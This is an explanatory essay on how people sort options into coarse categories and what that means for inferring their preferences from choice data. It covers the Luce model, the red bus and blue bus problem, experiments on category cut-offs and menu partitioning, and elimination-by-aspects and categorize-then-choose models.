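# Coarse categorical choice and what it means for inferring preferences

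## What choice data show and what a category is

Coarse categorical choice is choice by someone who sorts the options into a few groups and treats the members of a group alike for at least part of the decision. For example, a diner may settle on fish before reading the fish dishes, and a commuter may choose between bus and train before considering which bus to take. Economists and psychologists infer what people want from what they pick, and they must draw different inferences when a person compared groups but never compared the items. If the diner orders sole without having weighed it against the steak, his order is evidence about his preference between fish and meat but only weak evidence about his preference for sole.

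### Choice probabilities and the Luce model

Choice data record the options a person faced on each occasion, called a menu, and the one they chose. People often choose differently from the same menu. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not repeat their choice when the same options came up again. According to Sudano (2025), in *Categorize and randomize*, this variation may arise because one person's taste fluctuates or because the analyst has pooled the choices of many people.

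Theorists therefore describe choices with a stochastic choice function, a rule p(a, A) that gives the probability of picking option a from menu A. The probabilities within a menu add up to one, and an option that is not on the menu gets zero. If a café customer, over many mornings, orders tea half the time, coffee a third of the time and juice a sixth of the time, then p(tea, {tea, coffee, juice}) = 1/2.

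Utility is a number for how good an option is to the person. If people always took the option with the highest utility, the customer would drink tea every day. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, set out the standard way of getting from utilities to probabilities. Each option a has a fixed utility u(a), a fresh random disturbance (drawn from a Gumbel distribution) shifts each utility on each occasion, and the person takes whichever total is highest. The probability of picking a then works out as e^u(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole menu. Write w(a) for e^u(a), call it the option's weight, and the result is the Luce model, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959 and which econometricians call multinomial logit:

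p(a, A) = w(a) / (sum of w(b) over every b in A)

Weights of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice (utilities of about 1.10, 0.69 and 0) reproduce the café customer's choice frequencies. Only the ratios between weights matter, so 30, 20 and 10 would work equally well.

Now the café runs out of juice. Under the Luce model tea goes to 3/5 and coffee to 2/5, and the ratio between them stays at 3 to 2. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: for any menu A that contains a and b,

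p(a, A) / p(b, A) = p(a, {a, b}) / p(b, {a, b})

Luce proved that a stochastic choice function that gives every available option some chance of being chosen satisfies IIA exactly when some set of weights generates it. Evidence against IIA is therefore evidence against every possible set of weights. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) starts from Luce's result.

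Regularity is a milder condition. Adding an option x to a menu never raises the probability of another option:

p(a, A ∪ {x}) ≤ p(a, A)

When the juice comes back, the probability of choosing tea drops from 3/5 to 1/2, as regularity requires. The Luce model always satisfies regularity, because a new option increases the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. People's choices do not always satisfy it. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, describe an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of one group chose a nice pen over six dollars. A second group could also choose a worse pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%.

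With two options the Luce model becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a beats b = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b))

Analysts mostly use the model to infer scores from comparisons. Suppose coffee beats juice in two comparisons out of three and tea beats coffee in three out of five. If juice's score is set at 1, coffee's must be 2 and tea's 3, so the model predicts that tea will beat juice three times in four. Observed choices can contradict that prediction, which makes the model testable. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) restates the exact condition for three options. One score per option is enough if and only if multiplying the probabilities around the loop gives the same product in both directions: P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) = P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a), where P(a,b) is the probability that a beats b. For the three drinks, both sides equal 1/10.

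The Luce model is convenient, but Luce, looking back in 1977, also valued his axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard of consistency for people who choose with some randomness. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports this view by proving that the axiom amounts to ordinary consistency first about which options can be chosen at all, and then consistent probabilities among those that remain. So a person who violates IIA is either inconsistent or choosing among options other than those on the analyst's list.

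### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu supplied the best-known violation in his 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used records, not buses. As Kruis and colleagues quote it, a listener chooses a recording of the Debussy quartet with probability 3/5 over either of two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony, which are by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener chooses between the two Beethoven recordings with equal probability. The weights for Debussy and the two Beethoven recordings must therefore be in the ratio 3:2:2, so when all three are available, the Luce model gives Debussy a probability of 3/7. The model thus predicts that a listener who prefers Debussy to each Beethoven recording will choose Beethoven more often than not, merely because there are two Beethoven recordings.

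In the textbook version, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus on the same route, identical except for its paint. Because the train and the red bus have equal weights and the blue bus matches the red one, the Luce model predicts that the commuter will take each a third of the time. More plausibly, the train keeps its 50% and each bus gets 25%. The ratio of train to red bus would then rise from 1 to 2, which violates IIA. Regularity still holds, because no existing option's share rises.

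An analyst who trusts the Luce model can go wrong from either end:

| Menu | What the commuter does | Luce model fitted to the two-option menu | Luce model fitted to the three-option menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, red bus | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 67, 33 |
| Train, red bus, blue bus | 50, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 |

Someone who fitted the model before the blue bus arrived would forecast that the train would lose a third of its passengers, but it loses none. Someone who fitted it afterwards would find a weight of 2 for the train and 1 for each bus, and would wrongly conclude that this commuter likes the train twice as much as a bus. That conclusion also leads to a bad forecast. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes the same error with a car in place of the train. When one of the two buses is withdrawn, the fitted model raises the car's predicted share from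 1/2 to 2/3, although the traveller has no reason to change her habits.

The error can reverse a ranking. Gul and colleagues consider a commuter choosing among three buses in different colours and one train. The commuter picks any single bus over the train with probability 0.6, but when all four are available, picks each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. Every bus therefore ranks above the train in the pairwise choices but below it on the full menu. The commuter's view of buses and trains is the same in both cases, but the Luce model can account for the additional near-copies only by changing the weights.

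Identical buses are the extreme case. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a variant of the Luce model in which the train's share of the three-option menu can fall anywhere between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on one parameter. For options that are merely similar, a share between those two values seems the safer guess. Debreu offered a thought experiment, but *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) reports a 1963 experiment on situations that his review suggested. Kruis and colleagues judge that comparable experiments have since proved his intuition right. Psychologists call this pattern the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more choices from options like it than from options unlike it.

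Pairwise comparisons would not have exposed the problem here. Choices between the train and the red bus, the train and the blue bus, and the two buses all split evenly, so three equal Bradley–Terry scores fit them perfectly. Debreu's records also pass the loop test. In both cases, the problem appears only when someone is offered three options at once.

### What counts as a category

The obvious repair is to treat the two buses as one category. Sudano makes this testable by defining a category as a set of options whose choice probabilities meet two conditions. First, adding outside options must not change the relative odds within the set. If a commuter splits evenly between the red and blue buses when only buses run, the split must stay even when the train also runs. Second, once one member of the set is available, adding other members must not change the probability of choosing any outside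 option. A commuter who takes the train 50% of the time and each bus 25% meets both conditions. One who takes each of the three a third of the time fails the second, because adding the blue bus lowers the train's share from one half to one third.

The second condition is demanding. It implies that a comfortable bus and a shabby one do equally well against the train, since the commuter looks inside the category only after choosing it. Kovach and Tserenjigmid drop that condition and instead group two options when the ratio of their choice probabilities is the same in every menu, so a better set of buses can still draw people off the train. Nested logit, the most common applied model of choice with categories, uses categories of this kind. Under either definition, the choices determine the grouping. Gul and colleagues insist on this because if a commuter cares about colour, the buses' mechanical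 likeness doesn't matter to them, and inspecting the vehicles wouldn't settle how to group them.

Several other things can produce the same figures, or pass for a category in conversation.

A latent class is an unobserved group of choosers with similar tastes. Suppose half a town takes the train whatever else is running, while the other half takes any bus over the train and tosses a coin to choose between bus colours. The train's share is 50% whether there is one bus or two, and when there are two, each bus gets 25%. This is Debreu's pattern, but no resident has grouped the buses into a category. A Luce model that gives the disliked mode a weight near zero can match each resident's choices as closely as one likes. Tomlinson and Benson note that a mixture of people who each satisfy IIA need not satisfy it as a whole. Repeated observations of the same person would distinguish the two explanations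 here, because Debreu's commuter switches between train and bus from day to day and the residents of this town never do.

A consideration set is the part of the menu that the chooser notices. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, study a person who first selects some of the options and then randomises among those by logit. She never chooses an option she has left out, whereas a blue bus inside a category still gets a quarter of the trips. If attention is itself random, however, the two processes can produce the same choice shares. A commuter who each day notices only the first bus to arrive, and then tosses a coin between it and the train, also takes the train on 50% of trips and each bus on 25%.

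Two options can be equally good without belonging to the same category. Indifference is easy to mistake for a category because the two buses show both, but the commuter is just as evenly split between the train and the red bus, which are not in one category. In the Luce model, an analyst can swap one of two equally good options for the other without disturbing the rest of the menu, but adding the second beside the first takes choices from everything else. Adding a member to a category in Sudano's sense takes no choices from options outside it. Members of a category also need not be equally good. A commuter may take the comfortable bus over the shabby one four times in five and still treat "bus" as a single item when comparing it with the train.

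A coarse answer scale, such as five stars, limits what people can report. A reader may give two novels four stars each but always choose the same one over the other. The scale becomes a category only if people start to act on it. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) gives an example in which students or teachers group grades from 0 to 100 into broader bands and regard the grades within a band as essentially identical.

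### Not telling apart, and equally good

Even if the tests show that one person really does treat two options as one, she could be doing so for either of two quite different reasons. For inferring preferences, this distinction matters more than any of the confusions above.

Take two savers, Ann and Ben, who each choose repeatedly between a cash account and two funds, F and G, that track the same share index. Fund F charges 0.1% a year and fund G charges 1%. Ann has never read the fee pages. To her both are "an index fund", so she decides between cash and a fund and, if it is a fund, picks one at random. Ben knows the fees to the decimal, but his employer refunds them, so F and G leave him with the same money. He too decides between cash and a fund and then tosses a coin. Their choice probabilities agree on every menu:

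| Menu | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, F | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Cash, G | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| F, G | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Cash, F, G | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 25, 25 |

No statistical method can separate Ann and Ben on these data, however many choices it has, because the data contain no difference between them. An analyst who gives F and G equal utility is right about Ben but wrong about Ann by her own standards, assuming she prefers more money to less. If the index grows 5% a year, 10,000 becomes about 26,000 after twenty years in fund F and about 21,900 in fund G. Ann's even split between cash and funds is also suspect, because it depends on her beliefs about index funds in general, which may be wrong about both F and G.

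Both kinds of chooser appear in the literature, though they are not always labeled. Debreu's listener can presumably hear that the conductors differ, and the commuter can see the paint, but they find the options equally good. In *Learning to Choose with Categories*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2024) model a person closer to Ann. This person sorts options into "coarse similarity classes" and learns one value for each class by averaging the payoffs she has had from any of its members.

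We need a different kind of evidence to tell Ann and Ben apart. We could get it by showing both of them the two fees, with Ben's refund still in place, and offering the same menus again. Ann should then move to fund F. Ben should keep tossing his coin, because he has learned nothing new.

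## Evidence that people sort options, and reasons to sort coarsely

The commuter and the two savers are hypothetical, but an experimenter can test whether real people sort by changing how the options are grouped while keeping the options the same. Someone who judges each option by its own features has no reason to choose differently, so any shift in choices must come from the grouping or from something people infer from it.

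### Moving the line between "close" and "far"

Wang (2024), in *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes*, asked 193 people to choose between two studio flats. Studio A offered 500 square feet, 4 miles from the city centre. Studio B offered 400 square feet, 2 miles from it. Everyone saw these figures and imagined wanting a studio as large and as central as possible. A rental website also labelled the flats and stated its cut-offs openly. Wang randomly assigned each participant to one of two sets of cut-offs:

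| | Cut-offs at 450 sq ft and 5 miles | Cut-offs at 350 sq ft and 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Studio A (500 sq ft, 4 miles) | large, close | large, far |
| Studio B (400 sq ft, 2 miles) | small, close | large, close |

Both groups chose between the same two flats. With the cut-offs on the left, 61% chose studio A, compared with 29% with the cut-offs on the right. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the first group's choices would give studio A about 1.6 times the weight of studio B, while fitting it to the second group's would give it about 0.4 times the weight.

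Wang found the same pattern with other goods:

| Experiment | Participants | Option | Share when the cut-offs favour it | Share when they favour its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studios | 193 | Larger studio | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| Yogurts | 202, including a control group | Less fat, more sugar | 64.2% | 19.1% |
| Lotteries | 208 | Larger prize, lower chance | 71.7% | 41.2% |
| Smartphones | 201 | Longer battery life, less storage | 71.1% | 35.6% |
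| Air conditioners, cut-offs simply stated | 402 in this row and the next | Less electricity, more noise | 65.2% | 2.2% |
| Air conditioners, cut-offs "drawn" by letter | | Less electricity, more noise | 59.1% | 11.8% |

The effect remained in the yogurt experiment, which marked categories with dark and light blue instead of words. This suggests that the studio hunters weren't just drawn to the words "large" and "close" after reading that they wanted a large, close flat. In a control group that saw no categories, 35.8% chose the lower-fat yogurt. One set of cut-offs raised that share, and the other lowered it.

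The lottery experiment paid real money. One game gave a 16% chance of 50 cents, worth 8 cents on average, and the other gave a 26% chance of 25 cents, worth 6.5 cents. When the cut-offs favoured the second game, most people chose it despite its lower average payoff. The averages differed by only 1.5 cents, so this is weak evidence about how people choose when a mistake is expensive.

For the air conditioners, Wang told some participants that the cut-offs depended on letters they had picked from a meaningless list. The labels plainly had nothing to do with what counts as a quiet machine, but they still shifted choices by 47 percentage points, compared with 63 points when the website simply stated them. People may have taken some guidance from the cut-offs, but this can hardly explain the whole effect.

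Wang's explanation is that a boundary makes two values on opposite sides of it look further apart and two values on the same side look closer together. The smartphone experiment supports this for storage but not for battery life. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the difference between 64 and 128 gigabytes at 5.28 when both phones counted as "large" and at 6.31 when the boundary fell between them. Their ratings of the difference between 10 and 18 hours of battery life were almost the same without a boundary (5.68) as with one (5.72). Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

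The effect also appears outside choices between two options. Wang showed 300 people five cupcakes with 110 to 190 calories, with green labels for those below a cut-off and red for the others. Moving the cut-off from 140 to 160 calories changed only the 150-calorie cupcake from red to green. People then rated themselves more likely to buy it, at 4.95 rather than 4.24 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. In another experiment, 201 people stated what they would pay for two flashlights, one that lasted longer and one that weighed less. When the cut-offs favoured the longer-lasting one, they offered $21.98 for it and $17.01 for the lighter one. When the cut-offs favoured the lighter one, they offered $20.27 for the longer-lasting one and $21.82 for the lighter one. One participant would receive whichever flashlight they had valued more, so people had a reason to rank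 the two honestly but not to state accurate amounts.

If the studio hunters had looked only at the labels, everyone would have chosen studio A, because under the first set of cut-offs it matched B on distance and beat it on size. But 39% chose B, so at least those people took account of the actual distances. We can't tell from the averages whether everyone gave the labels some weight. We would see the same figures if 32% of people followed the labels completely and the other 68% ignored them, choosing studio A 43% of the time. Wang observed only one choice per person in each experiment, so a mixture of these two groups fits the data as well as a single population of mildly coarse choosers.

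These results also complicate the test proposed for Ann, the saver who had never read the fees. We expected her to switch funds once she saw them. But category boundaries affected the choices of Wang's participants even though they could see the exact figures, so showing people the details may not stop them from thinking in categories.

### Regrouping a menu

A menu can also group whole options together. When the grouping changes, people tend to spread choices or money differently over the same options, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found this effect when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over future periods and picked several items from a menu. Williams et al. (2020) list snacks, wine and charitable giving among the areas where other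 researchers have observed it.

Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, trace the effect to a bias towards even allocation. People start by giving each group the same amount and then adjust too little towards what they want. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, illustrate this with two retirement plans. An even split puts two thirds of the money in stocks when the plan lists domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, but only one third when it lists stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds.

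Suppose an employee wants 60% of her savings in stocks but moves only halfway from the even split to her own view. She will put 63% in stocks under the first plan and 47% under the second. An analyst who sees only one of these figures will mistake it for her preference. An analyst who sees both can work out her preference, provided the employee uses the same rule each time. Regrouping moved the even split by 33 points and her allocation by about 17, so the even split must carry half the weight. Given that weight, the analyst can calculate her preferred 60% from either figure.

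The largest reported effect comes from *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020), in which graduate students divided university aid among arbitrarily drawn income brackets. An even split across six brackets, for example, would give the poorer half of families 83% of the aid if five of the brackets covered that half, but only 17% if one did.

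Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the 2005 studies with 607 Americans recruited online. Two of them give effects in standard deviations, here with 95% confidence intervals:

| Study | Original effect | Li's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, financial aid | 3.54 (3.10 to 3.98) | 2.12 (1.92 to 2.32) |
| Study 2, charitable funds | 1.34 (0.56 to 2.12) | 0.43 (0.27 to 0.59) |

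Both effects replicated, but they were much smaller than in the original studies. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 2.12 means that a random person from one group will give more to the favoured brackets than a random person from the other group about 93% of the time. For an effect of 0.43, the figure is 62%, where chance would be 50%. The original estimate for charities was imprecise. The width of its interval implies only about 30 participants, compared with roughly 200 in the financial aid study.

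The original analysis may also have exaggerated the effects. Leonardo Cohen, who reviewed Li's plan before the data came in, objected in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) that the 2005 analysis applied a t-test to percentages, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. He thought this might account for the very large effect in Study 1. He also suspected a misunderstanding in the charity task. Participants first divided 100% between national and international funds, then another 100% among the national funds, and some might not realise that the second 100% was only the national share of the first.

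In the third study, Li again found that grouping a list of wines changed which ones people selected, with a test statistic of 26.6 compared with 23.57 in the original study. Fox and colleagues had also reported that the effect was weaker among people with more experience of telling the options apart, but Li did not find this (p = 0.84). People's stated desire for variety didn't predict the effect either.

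Other follow-ups gave mixed results. In one of the 2005 studies, people picked several candies from bowls, and the way the candies were distributed among the bowls seemed to affect their choices. Zax, Bass and colleagues reused this design in three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear evidence of partition dependence in children. They question whether this design reliably produces the effect, but do not dispute that the effect exists. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested with 603 people whether the way a question divides the possible events changes the probabilities people give. They found support for this, but described the effect as "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected".

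### When people choose only one item

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that grouping also affects the choice of a single item, which an even split cannot explain because there is nothing to split. In their first study, 299 people chose a film, a book, a magazine subscription and a charity, and some later received what they had chosen. Each menu had six items in two groups of three, with one group listed item by item and the other packed into a single line. For example, 85% of people chose an animal charity when those charities had separate lines, compared with 53% when they shared a line. The average difference across the four menus was 36 percentage points.

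An effect of 36 points is large compared with what the layout alone could produce. Someone with no preferences who picks one of the four lines at random, and then picks one item if the line contains three, will choose from a given group 75% of the time when its items have separate lines and 25% when they share one, a difference of 50 points. Someone who ignores the layout will show no difference.

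The team also tested choices involving risk and generosity. They drew boxes around pie charts of six gambles. Among 199 people, the share choosing a riskier gamble rose from 7% to 22% when each risky gamble had its own box. Another 801 people divided ten dollars with a stranger. The share giving at least two dollars was 73% when the menu split the larger gifts into several ranges, but 54% when it split the smaller gifts. The effect averaged 28 percentage points across all seven studies.

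People may respond to the layout without treating grouped items alike. Tannenbaum and colleagues argue that many of them take the layout as a hint about popularity. A diner who sees three cookies listed separately and "ice cream" on one line may conclude that most customers order cookies. In a study of 154 people, participants expected the group whose items were listed separately to attract more choices, by 23 percentage points on average, and these beliefs accounted statistically for about half the effect on choice. In a more direct test with another 302 people, some estimated the popularity of each group before seeing the grouped menu, which should have made them less open to the hint. Doing so reduced the effect from 41 points to 29.

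That fall supports the popularity explanation, but most of the effect remained. Some people may have revised their estimates when they saw the menu, or the remaining effect may have another cause. For example, people may pay more attention to items listed on their own lines. If so, the effect should reverse for unpleasant options, because dwelling on a chore makes it less appealing. But when 201 people chose among household chores, they still preferred the separately listed ones, 82% against 44%.

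Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood proposed another explanation in *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference* (1999). People are more likely to compare options within a group than across groups, and when every option has real drawbacks, comparison makes each of them less attractive, so an option loses appeal when it is grouped with others. On this account, people look at the members of a group more closely than they otherwise would, which is almost the opposite of treating them alike.

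The explanation matters for inferring preferences. One diner may conclude from the menu that cookies are popular, and her order may be sensible given that belief. Another may just pick a line before thinking about what it contains. Both order cookies more often when each kind has its own line, so an observer can't tell from their orders alone which explanation applies.

### Why several coarse questions can beat one fine one

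Economists have offered reasons a sensible person might sort coarsely. In *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage*, Mandler (2016) considers someone who starts without preferences and must build them from criteria. The person uses each criterion to sort all the options into categories and compare those categories. Size could be one criterion, with the categories "large" and "small", and distance another.

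Each added criterion can split the existing categories further. Size alone separates studios into two kinds, adding distance makes four, and adding quiet or noisy makes eight. With n yes-or-no criteria, a person can distinguish up to 2^n kinds of option, so ten criteria are enough for 1,024. In general, the maximum is the number of categories in each criterion multiplied together.

Suppose the first category of each criterion is free, since a criterion with one category distinguishes nothing, and each further category costs one unit of effort. A person with six units can spend them in several ways:

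| Criteria | Cost | Kinds of option distinguished, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One with seven categories | 6 | 7 |
| Two with four categories each | 6 | 16 |
| Three with three categories each | 6 | 27 |
| Six with two categories each | 6 | 64 |

Mandler gives the exact condition under which two categories per criterion are always best. Write cost(e) for the cost of a criterion with e categories, and assume that the costs of separate criteria add up. Then every efficient set of criteria consists only of two-category criteria if and only if, for every whole number e above 2,

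cost(e) > cost(2) × log₂ e, with log₂ e rounded up to a whole number

The reasoning behind the condition is that someone can replace one eight-category criterion with three two-category criteria, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This saves effort whenever the eight-category criterion takes more than three times as much effort as a two-category one. The requirement is weak, because it can hold even if the effort added by each additional category shrinks towards zero.

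The argument for sorting coarsely can still fail. Price tags let a shopper rank every product finely with almost no effort, so she gains little by asking first whether an item is cheap and then whether it is very cheap. The figure of 2^n also assumes that every combination of categories occurs. In a city where all the large studios are far from the centre and all the small ones are close, size and distance together separate only two kinds of studio instead of four. Mandler also counts all distinctions equally, so separating red cars from blue ones counts as much as separating safe cars from dangerous ones.

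Each criterion in Mandler's result is coarse, but a person who uses ten of them can make very fine distinctions, so the result is not a case for treating many options as equal. Under some further conditions on how she combines the criteria, her choices fit one complete and consistent ranking, with ties only between options that no criterion separates. An analyst could then fit an ordinary model of preferences to her choices without noticing the categories.

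### Why ignoring a payoff can pay in a game

*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* gives a reason that has nothing to do with saving effort. In a game, a player may gain by treating different payoffs as equal if the other player can see that she does so. The illustration is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
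|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 11 | 1 |

Players who care about every point will both defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. They each end up with 1 point, although they could have had 10.

Now suppose both players look only at the leading digit of any two-digit payoff, so they treat 10 and 11 as the same. Neither sees any gain from defecting if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is stable. If one player started counting every point, she would defect. If her opponent could see that she had changed, he would expect this and defect as well, since he can still tell 1 from 0, and she would end up with 1 instead of 10.

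In a coarse-utility equilibrium, each player maximizes her own coarse payoff, and neither could raise her actual payoff by grouping payoffs differently, after accounting for the other player's response. A player can group only adjacent payoffs, so she can ignore the difference between 10 and 11 but cannot prefer 10 to 11.

Cooperation depends on the other player noticing a switch to counting every point. If he notices with probability p, a player who switches gets 11 when he misses it and 1 when he notices, so her expected payoff is 11 − 10p. With these payoffs, she gains by switching whenever p is below one tenth. The paper's general result is similar. When players almost never see each other's groupings, coarse payoffs support only the outcomes that ordinary equilibrium already allows, which here means mutual defection.

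Bargaining is a more familiar case. A car buyer might decide to treat $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000, hoping the dealer will offer something near $16,000. The buyer can tell the two higher prices apart, but he refuses to act on the difference because refusing may change the dealer's offer.

### Do people sort for these reasons?

Mandler shows that sorting can save effort, and the prisoner's dilemma shows that it can improve an outcome. Neither is evidence that people sort because of these benefits, since a habit can be useful by accident, or useful in some settings and harmful in others. To show that they do, we need to find that people sort more where the proposed benefit is larger.

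If people sort to save effort, they should rely less on categories when the comparison is easy. Wang's studio hunters compared only two flats, with two numbers for each, and people in separate surveys said they were familiar with such attributes and confident in judging them. The labels still moved choices by 32 points. People should also ignore uninformative labels, but most of the effect remained when the cut-offs for the air conditioners appeared to come from meaningless letters. People may well acquire the habit of sorting on long menus and carry it over to short ones, which would reconcile these results with the effort-saving explanation. But in that case these experiments cannot support the explanation either.

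Experience should matter too, since experts can tell options apart with little effort. The 2005 wine study supported this prediction, but Li's replication did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite related work in which regrouping a list of treatments moved practising physicians' choices by 11 points on average, compared with 28 points in their own studies. But the physicians were responding to hypothetical medical cases, while participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' studies were mostly choosing things like films and desserts, so expertise is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

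A better test of Mandler's explanation would let people draw their own categories. The experimenter could vary how hard it is to tell the options apart and measure how many criteria people use and how finely they divide each one. In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the categories. Wang's participants used two per attribute because Wang drew one boundary on each. We therefore know that people respond to categories they are given, but not that they would have formed the same ones, or any, on their own.

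The strategic explanation has even less direct support. Someone choosing a yogurt has no opponent to influence, so commitment cannot be the immediate reason for following the blue labels. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* cites a meta-analysis that found 37% cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments, but people may also cooperate out of kindness or because they misunderstand the game. A low rate of cooperation wouldn't count against the theory either, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however the players group their payoffs. The paper treats how people come to group payoffs as a "black box". One could test the idea by varying whether opponents in the same game can learn how a player groups payoffs. If commitment is the reason, coarse grouping should be more common when opponents can see it.

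The experiments also leave open how categories change the way people treat an option. When Wang's cut-offs favoured the quieter air conditioner, only 2.2% of people chose the noisier one. The rest may have weighed noise against electricity, with the categories making the difference in noise seem much larger. Or they may have ruled out any machine whose noise was merely "average" before looking at the electricity figures. With only two machines to choose from, the choices don't show whether people discarded an option or considered it and strongly disliked it.

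## Categories that remove options before the choice

If some of Wang's participants did rule out the noisier air conditioner immediately, they used its category as a filter and chose from what was left. A buyer who does this never compares the discarded option with the one she chose, so her choice is weak evidence about which of the two she would have liked better.

### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) treats each option as a set of aspects, such as "by Beethoven" or "under $20". Each aspect has a weight. The chooser draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains. She ignores any aspect that all the remaining options share, because it can't separate them.

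Debreu's listener, who picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording three times in five, makes a good test. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, work through his choice in symbols. To put numbers on it, give "Debussy" a weight of 6, "Beethoven" a weight of 3 and each of the two Beethoven conductors a weight of 1. Against a single Beethoven recording, Debussy wins with probability 6/(6 + 3 + 1) = 3/5, as Debreu supposed. With all three records on the menu, the weights add up to 11 and the first draw can go four ways:

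- "Debussy" (6/11): both Beethoven recordings go, and the listener takes Debussy.
- The first conductor (1/11): only his recording is left.
- The second conductor (1/11): only his recording is left.
- "Beethoven" (3/11): Debussy goes. Only the conductors now separate the other two records, so each wins half the time.

Debussy gets 6/11, or 55%, and each Beethoven recording gets 1/11 + 3/22 = 5/22, or 23%. The Luce model gave Debussy 43%. If we move weight from the conductors to "Beethoven", so that the two recordings become nearly identical, Debussy's share rises towards 60%.

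The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give an example where the ranking reverses. In pairwise choices, a Lexus beats a Ford Focus 54 to 46 and an Infiniti beats it 56 to 44. But when all three are for sale, the Focus leads with 43%, ahead of the Infiniti (38%) and the Lexus (19%). The two luxury cars share most of their attractive aspects, so they split the buyers who choose by those aspects.

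Kohli and Jedidi note that elimination by aspects is a random utility model, which means that drawing a complete ranking of the options at random on each occasion can reproduce its choice probabilities. All such models satisfy regularity (adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen), so elimination by aspects cannot explain why adding a worse pen made the nice pen more popular. The model also has no fixed ranking of whole options for an analyst to recover, only the weights of the aspects.

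### Discarding whole categories

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, keep the filter but add a fixed preference. Their chooser has one relation that compares categories and another that compares single options. She proceeds in two steps:

1. If the menu contains all of category R and all of category S, and she ranks R above S, she discards every member of S.
2. Among the survivors, she takes the option that she prefers to each of the others.

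The categories she compares cannot share options and must together contain at least three, so the filter never applies to a menu of two. Categories she doesn't compare with each other can overlap. For example, she could sort the same products by price and by brand.

Suppose a visitor has a list of restaurants from her hotel and ranks Italian food above Mexican as a rule. The list has a trattoria, a pizzeria and a taqueria:

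| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Trattoria, pizzeria | Trattoria |
| Pizzeria, taqueria | Pizzeria |
| Taqueria, trattoria | Taqueria |
| All three | Trattoria |

The pairwise choices form a cycle. No utilities can produce them, because the trattoria would need a higher utility than the pizzeria, the pizzeria a higher one than the taqueria, and the taqueria a higher one than the trattoria. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, predictably produced such cycles under particular experimental conditions. The categorize-then-choose model allows all four choices. On the full list, the Italian category is complete, so the visitor discards the taqueria and then prefers the trattoria to the pizzeria. When the pizzeria is missing, the category is incomplete, so she compares the taqueria with the trattoria directly and picks the taqueria.

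Utility maximization without ties requires that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP. Manzini and Mariotti replace it with a milder condition, Weak WARP:

If a person picks x from {x, y} and also from a larger menu that includes y, then she does not pick y from any menu that includes both x and y and whose options all appear in the larger menu.

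They prove that, in data that include every pair, a person's choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy Weak WARP. To see why choices that fit the model satisfy Weak WARP, suppose she prefers x to y but picks y from the middle menu. She must have filtered x out, so the middle menu contains a category that includes x and another category that she ranks above it. The large menu contains both categories too, so she also filters x out there and cannot pick it.

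A violation needs menus of three different sizes, so it takes at least four options. For example, if a second Mexican restaurant, a cantina, is added to the list, the model rules out a visitor choosing the taqueria over the trattoria in a pair, the trattoria when the pizzeria joins them, and the taqueria again when the cantina joins too. But she could sensibly choose this way if she picks the cuisine with more restaurants and, when the numbers are equal, her favourite place. She would then fail the test even though she sorts by category at least as much as the first visitor does.

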